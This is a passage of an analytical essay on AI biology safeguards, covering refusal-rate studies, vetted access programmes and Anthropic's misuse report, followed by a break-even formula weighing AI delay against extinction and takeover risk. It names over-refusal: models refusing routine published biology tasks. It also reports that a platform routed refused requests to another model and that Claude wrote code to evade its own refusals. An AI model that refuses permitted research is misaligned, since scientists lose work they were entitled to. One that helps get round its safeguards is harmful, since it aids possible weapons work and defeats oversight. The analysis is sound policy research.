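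Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62% on the tasks with hidden hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The researchers chose routine tasks with alarming language and kept such language out of the hazardous ones. The rates therefore don't show how much ordinary biology the filters block, though a real attacker would also avoid alarming words.

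Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model had examined the task. Filters blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model refused only 4% after reasoning about them. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok caught slightly more of the hidden hazards when Wintermute and colleagues asked them to judge how dangerous the tasks were instead of doing them. They correctly refused 14.5 to 19.6% of those hazards, up from 13%.

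Anthropic's models did better on a test from the biosecurity group SecureBio. According to *BioTIER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score for refusing dangerous requests, at 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the requests it was supposed to answer. Most of the requests it refused unnecessarily were close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous.

Even a filter this accurate would stop far more scientists than attackers, because attackers are rare. If one biology request in 10,000 were dangerous, out of a million requests the filter would stop about 96 of the 100 dangerous ones and 237,000 harmless ones. That is roughly 2,500 harmless requests for every dangerous one. The real ratio would probably be lower, since most everyday requests are easier to recognise as harmless than those in the test.

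A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model is safe. Weidener and colleagues found that 19 models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same 141 protein-design requests. They scored each model by how much more often it refused risky requests than harmless ones, so a model that refused everything or nothing would score zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although six models refused more requests overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky requests.

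Their scoring also has a weakness. One of the "risky" requests was for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein might be an antidote. A model that refuses this request scores better even if the person asking is trying to treat patients.

### Checking the researcher instead of the request

Filters screen requests with little information about who is making them, so developers have begun to vet users. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service after OpenAI considers factors that include their biosafety and security controls.

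OpenAI also has a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the company would reserve it for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. Selected customers got a preview in April, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced that eligible organisations worldwide could use the model from 11 September. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reported that, under a related programme, OpenAI pays for vetted developers to use it to build early-warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines. If the programme works, the same abilities that make a biological attack easier would also help to stop one.

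Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life-science professionals looser safeguards. Its *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August that the first participants had enrolled. Anthropic is also working with the US government on access to its most capable models.

Some scientists fear that vetting will favour well-connected institutions. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, an academic complains of blanket refusals for ordinary biomedical research and worries about scientists in Brazil and other countries outside the main research centres. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, another researcher describes safeguards that hindered work intended to prevent disease. These individual complaints cannot show how common the problem is, but OpenAI's admission makes them more credible.

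Developers also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that Anthropic intends to run drug programmes itself. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes work its researchers did with Mythos and Opus models while the company blocked life-science research in its most capable model. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for the block, but an outside body would be better placed to decide which of its future competitors can use its best model.

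Vetting can fail too. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work and so could have passed an interview about their intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He would presumably have qualified for trusted access.

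### Leaving viruses out of open models

Filters and vetting can do little about a model that anyone can download. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from a vast range of species, therefore left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, to make the model less useful for designing dangerous viruses. The omission probably also makes it less useful for developing vaccines, and for gene therapies that use harmless viruses to carry genes into cells.

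Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) explains the main weakness of this approach, which is that other people can retrain an open model on virus data that is still online. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants to limit access to the most sensitive data to legitimate researchers. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls of this kind. Controlling the data would be more effective than leaving it out of one model, but only if the data has not already been widely copied.

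### The misuse that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic did not name the scientists or say that any of them intended harm.

| Research | Possible benefit | Possible danger | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
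| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Vaccines and treatments | A more harmful virus | Blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| Bird flu | Earlier warning of natural pandemic strains | A strain adapted to mammals | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Weakened viruses | Knowledge of how these viruses evade immunity | Allowed Opus 5 to draft a grant application in about an hour |
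| Animal venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Mostly allowed |
| Redesigned toxins | New treatments | Toxic agents whose identity the researcher obscured | Mostly allowed |

The bird flu case is the best evidence that the filters work. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers let most of the work in the venom and toxin cases through because Anthropic designed them to keep novices from making known weapons.

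The chikungunya case shows how determined users respond to safeguards. The scientists were customers of a platform that disguised their location, and its developer arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days. Claude wrote much of the code for avoiding its own refusals, because the developer described the task as fixing excessive caution.

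In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a biosecurity specialist who reviewed the cases before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than Anthropic's evidence. The company also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most ordinary civilian science. Reuters noted some scepticism about the report. Outsiders can't check the cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

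Anthropic concludes that vetted access is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities, because no classifier can reliably detect intent. The venom case supports this, but it also shows that caution might hinder medical research. Research on snake venom led to captopril, and a researcher with the same tools and honest aims could be looking for another such drug.

### Too strict, too weak, and how to tell

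David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot that gave him dangerous advice he had not thought to ask for, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). The company then added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. His experience shows that a safeguard can miss something an expert would recognise at once, but not whether an amateur could have acted on the advice.

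Wintermute and colleagues make the best case that some limits are too broad. The routine tasks in their study came from published research, so a model that refuses them is stricter than the journals that printed the methods. They also point out that a model's safeguards are only one layer of defence. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, laboratories have safety committees, and producing a weapon is difficult in practice. These other layers justify some tolerance of risk, though an attacker may get past them more easily with a model's help.

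People who think the safeguards are too strict and people who think they are too weak could both be right, about different models or even the same one. A filter might block antivenom research and still miss a toxin hidden in a file. Better detection would help patients and reduce the danger of misuse, without sacrificing one goal for the other.

Where that choice remains, the comparison depends on how much a safeguard lowers the risk of a pandemic and how many people die because it delays treatments. Nobody has measured either well. If a safeguard lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 20 million people by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an average of 20,000 lives a year. If it also delayed by a year treatments that would have saved 20,000 people in that time, the gain and loss would cancel out for that year. If it lowered the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, it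 would save an average of 2,000 lives a year, fewer than would be lost to the delay.

Researchers could estimate the danger by giving beginners harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for misuse, then comparing the results of those who have an unrestricted model with those who have a filtered one or only a search engine. Companies could help estimate how much the safeguards hold back medical research by publishing how often they refuse professional biologists, how many of those biologists later get vetted access, how long they wait and what happens to their projects. Figures by country would show whether the complaint about Brazil is typical.

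Companies would also need to share data on where people go after a refusal. If attackers switch to another model, as the chikungunya platform did, one company's filter prevents little harm. But honest scientists can switch too, so counting refusals would overstate how much the filter hinders medical research.

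## What one year of delay costs and what it must buy

The calculation that weighs a biology filter against the risk of a pandemic also works for delaying advanced AI as a whole. Some patients die because a delay makes their treatments arrive late, but the delay saves lives if it makes extinction less likely. Optimists and pessimists can put their own numbers into the formula. It is only an illustration, because it leaves out much of what they care about, but it shows which of their disagreements change the answer.

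### The break-even formula

The formula needs four numbers:

- D is the number of people who die each year. UN figures in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) put it at about 62 million.
- N is the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023).
- s is the share of yearly deaths that AI-driven medicine would prevent once its treatments arrive.
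- f is the fraction of a delay to AI that becomes a delay to medicine. If AI comes a year late and treatments come three months late, f is 0.25.

A one-year delay costs f × s × D lives. If it lowers the chance of extinction by Δ, it saves Δ × N lives on average. The two are equal when:

Δ = f × s × D / N

Suppose AI would prevent every death, and a delay made its treatments arrive a full year late. The delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points, matching the 0.76% of people who die each year. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would save more lives than the delay lost, but cutting it to 9.5% would save fewer. Logan Riggs proposed nearly the same rule in a LessWrong discussion of *Winning the power to lose* (Grace, 2025), with the yearly death rate rounded up to 1%.

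If AI cured only cancer, the delay would have to achieve much less. *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, estimates that cancer killed 9.8 million people in 2024.

| Deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost in a year's delay if f = 1 | Break-even cut in extinction risk, f = 1 | Break-even cut, f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every death | 62 million | 0.76 points | 0.19 points |
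| Half of all deaths | 31 million | 0.38 points | 0.09 points |
| Every cancer death | 9.8 million | 0.12 points | 0.03 points |

The share s should include only deaths that would still happen without the delayed AI. The American Cancer Society reports that nearly half of cancer deaths could be avoided by changing risk factors. If prevention had already avoided all of these deaths, the figure for cancer would fall from 0.12 points to about 0.06. But people still smoke decades after learning that smoking causes cancer, so many of these deaths will probably happen anyway.

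The value of f depends on how much AI speeds up medicine. Suppose a cure needs another 50 years of ordinary progress, and AI makes progress ten times as fast. If the AI arrives today, the cure takes five years. If it arrives in a year, ordinary research completes one year's worth of the work before then, and the remaining 49 years' worth takes 4.9 years with AI. Patients then get the cure after 5.9 years, which is 0.9 years later than without the delay. In general, f = 1 − 1/k, where k is how many times faster medicine advances with the delayed AI than with the AI it already has.

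Estimates of k are weak and vary widely. Amodei's tenfold speed-up is a forecast about systems that did not exist when he made it. The trial data so far, from small samples and older AI, suggest that AI might raise a drug's chance of approval from 12.5% to 15.6%. If medicine advanced in proportion to the number of approved drugs, k would be 1.25 and f would be 0.2.

### What each position implies

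Few people in this debate give values for s or f, so the values in this table are rough interpretations of their forecasts.

| Position | s | f | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: everyone keeps a young adult's death rate | 0.97 | 1 | 0.73 points |
| Amodei: tenfold progress and cures for most diseases | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.54 points |
| Tenfold progress, but only against cancer | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.11 points |
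| Javorsky: experiments and institutions hold cancer research back | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 points |
| Piper: cancer treatment improves at its usual rate | 0.16 | 0 | None |

Bostrom's own model asks more of a delay, because it assumes that 2.5% of people die each year instead of 0.76%.

If the bottleneck argument is right and slow experiments determine when cures arrive, AI will benefit patients less than promised, so a pause would also do them less harm. A person who doubts that AI will speed up cancer research can't consistently claim that a pause would kill millions of cancer patients. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain how AI would get past the bottlenecks.

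Not every bottleneck lowers f. A long trial doesn't, because starting it a year late only makes it end a year late. But if hospitals can test only ten drugs a year and a hundred are already waiting, finding more drugs a year sooner helps hardly anyone, so f is lower. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotech company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer by itself but will be a critical part of how people cure it. If he is right, f could be close to 1 even though AI is not enough on its own.

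Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to the chance that anyone survives to receive the treatments. If superintelligence had a 95% chance of killing everyone, patients would get its cures in only one case in 20. A year's delay would then need to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.04 percentage points to break even, even if a safe superintelligence would prevent every death. If the risk were 10%, the same adjustment would lower the break-even figure only from 0.76 points to 0.68.

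### How much safety a year might buy

The evidence on what a delay would achieve is even weaker. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observed that researchers had worked hard on predicting when advanced AI would arrive, but apparently much less on how its arrival date affects the risk. The best-known estimates since then are personal guesses.

In the discussion of Grace's essay, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a half or a third. The pause would start once AI could do all the work of safety researchers. It would stop only improvements in the systems' underlying abilities, so companies could keep finding new uses for the AI they had.

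A short pause at that stage could greatly increase the amount of safety work. Developers in a race might spend only a few months there and put 7% of their effort into safety. If they spent two years there and put in 70%, safety work would get roughly ten times as long and ten times the share of effort. How much safer the AI would become depends on how hard the remaining problems are, which nobody knows.

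In the same discussion, Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within 30 years at roughly 4%. He was very sceptical that a one-year pause would meaningfully reduce that risk, because he thinks safety researchers learn from building AI and seeing how people use it, and a pause would interrupt that learning.

To break even, a two-year delay would have to cut extinction risk by about 1.5 percentage points in the most demanding case, where AI would prevent every death. If the risk is 10%, cutting it by a third removes 3.3 points, easily enough. If it is 4%, cutting it by a third removes 1.3 points, slightly too little, but cutting it by half removes two. So even someone who accepts Barnett's estimate of the risk might favour the pause if Greenblatt is right about what it would achieve. At a 4% risk, though, a delay of more than about five years could not break even in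 this case, because it would have to remove more than the whole risk.

Greenblatt's figures are for takeover, which some people might survive. He thinks this could change the result by a factor of two for someone who cares only about people alive now. Halving the 3.3 points leaves about 1.7, so the pause would still be barely worthwhile at a 10% risk.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives estimates of takeover risk that range from 7%, with ten years for safety work and strong international cooperation, to 75%, with almost no safety effort. Spread over ten years, the difference is 6.8 percentage points a year, about nine times the highest break-even figure. But the plans also differ in how hard governments and companies try, so only part of the difference comes from the extra time.

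A group that includes Greenblatt has since developed the ten-year plan in detail in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Another author, Daniel Kokotajlo, still puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The group puts the chance that governments will adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20%.

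If superintelligence would prevent every death and patients lost the full ten years, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by 7.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. If the plan left a 15% risk, the risk without it would have to be about 23% to justify the delay. But the plan lets AI reach roughly the level of top human experts before the long pause, and doctors and biologists could use those systems throughout. If that reduced patients' loss to a quarter (f = 0.25), the risk without the plan would need to be only about 17%. Patients would lose more from a complete freeze of the same length, because medicine would have only today's AI.

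### Years of life, illness and consent

Delaying a cancer cure looks less harmful if we count years of life lost instead of lives lost. The average person would lose about 40 years to extinction, while a cure would give each person it saved about 13, judging by the Japanese figures. The break-even cut in extinction risk therefore falls from 0.12 points to 0.04. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because people in poorer countries often die of cancer younger. If AI ended ageing, however, someone who died during the delay would lose as many future years as anyone killed by AI, so the break-even cut would stay at 0.76 points.

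Death counts also leave out the illness that a cure would prevent. IARC estimates that doctors diagnosed 20.6 million people with cancer in 2024, more than twice the number who died of it. If a cure spared each of them suffering equal to the loss of one healthy year, a year's delay would do about a sixth more harm. The agency expects 34.4 million new cases a year by 2050, so a year's delay would probably harm more people then.

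The formula also doesn't account for who agrees to the risk. David Patterson, another commenter on Grace's essay, imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that had a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. The injection would add decades to her life expectancy, but almost any parent would be furious. Someone replied that early smallpox inoculation was a similar gamble, though with different odds.

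### Future generations

Including people not yet born lowers the break-even figure, because extinction would then mean more lives lost. Counting one future generation as large as the present one halves the figure, from 0.76 points to 0.38. Counting 99 such generations reduces it to less than 0.01 points.

Greenblatt would accept a year's delay for a 0.002-point cut in risk if deaths in the meantime were the only harm from waiting. Another commenter, habryka, guessed that society would set the figure at about 0.01 points. He doubted that any government facing the choice directly would accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner. Greenblatt replied that governments already seem to tolerate large risks from nuclear weapons.

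Barnett thinks ordinary moral views imply a figure closer to one percentage point than to 0.1, because people spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt answers that society also spends little on curing ageing, and that people care more about children and young adults than about extending old age. He suggests about 0.1 points, roughly half the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties. Spending is poor evidence for either figure, because few people have considered this trade-off when deciding what to buy or how to vote.

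One critic of Bostrom complained that choosing an ethical framework settles the answer in advance. Judging by the break-even figures, this is largely right. Changing whose lives count can move the figure from 0.76 points to 0.002, a factor of nearly 400, while assuming a slightly earlier cure for cancer instead of a cure for everything changes it by a factor of about 25.

But caring about the distant future does not automatically favour delay. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that the usual case for delay depends on more than utilitarian reasoning. If AI systems could live valuable lives, a future without humans might still contain much wellbeing, so a utilitarian who wants delay has to explain why that future would be worse. Most people would surely object to being replaced, however happy their replacements were. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that the coming century could lock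 in values, institutions and the distribution of power for a very long time. A delay could change who holds that power even if it did not change the risk of extinction.

### Other dangers and pauses that fail

Advanced AI might protect people from other catastrophes, in which case delaying it leaves them exposed for longer. *Differential technological development*, an older paper, models this effect and estimates that getting advanced AI a year sooner lowers the other risks of extinction by 0.16 points. Including this raises the break-even figure from 0.76 points to 0.92 if AI would prevent every death. If AI would cure only cancer, the figure rises from 0.12 to 0.28, so the protection counts for more than the cure. The model's inputs are guesses too, and AI could increase some of the same risks.

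A longer delay also allows more time for a shock that would leave less careful people in control of AI. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a shock at about 1% a year. If it raised the risk from AI by ten points, each year of waiting would add 0.1 points of risk on average. This is largely why he raises his own figure from 0.002 points to 0.1.

Plan A, the ten-year plan, rejects a complete shutdown on the grounds that such an agreement would become unstable. Critics quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (thezvi) worry that computing power would also build up under Plan A, which would be dangerous if the deal collapsed. Soares doubts the plan would work as written, because he expects humans and AIs working together on safety to settle on wrong answers. He still thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down. A pause that failed to reduce the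 risk would still delay treatments, and patients would die waiting for them.

### When cures and dangers arrive together

As Barnett points out, cures and dangers both depend on very capable AI, so a comparison should not assume powerful AI for one and weak AI for the other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will soon be able both to prevent every death and to kill everyone, and that otherwise it will do neither. If AI becomes that powerful, a year's delay must cut the risk by 0.76 percentage points to break even, and in this example the delay cuts it by two. If AI stays weak, the delay doesn't change the number of deaths. Averaging the two cases halves both numbers, so the delay is still worthwhile.

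General doubt about how powerful AI will become is therefore not a reason for or against delay, but doubt about only the cures or only the dangers is. The two may well differ, partly because an attacker can skip clinical trials and partly because researchers might find many of the cures with systems too weak to take over the world. Delaying stronger systems would then harm patients much less.

### What a fair comparison must state

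- Which AI systems the delay would hold back, for how long, and which ones doctors and researchers could keep using.
- Which deaths and illnesses the delayed AI would prevent, and how many of them ordinary medicine or better access to care would prevent anyway.
- How much later patients would get treatments, and whether AI or something else determines the date.
- The risk of catastrophe with and without the delay, in percentage points, and whether "catastrophe" means extinction, takeover or something else.
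- What people would do with the extra time to make AI safer, and how the delay could fail or make things worse.
- Which other dangers AI might reduce or increase.
- Whether the comparison counts lives or years of life, how much weight future generations get, and who has agreed to the risk.
- Whether it assumes equally capable AI when estimating the cures and the dangers.
- Which numbers are measurements and which are guesses, and how far each guess could change before the answer did.
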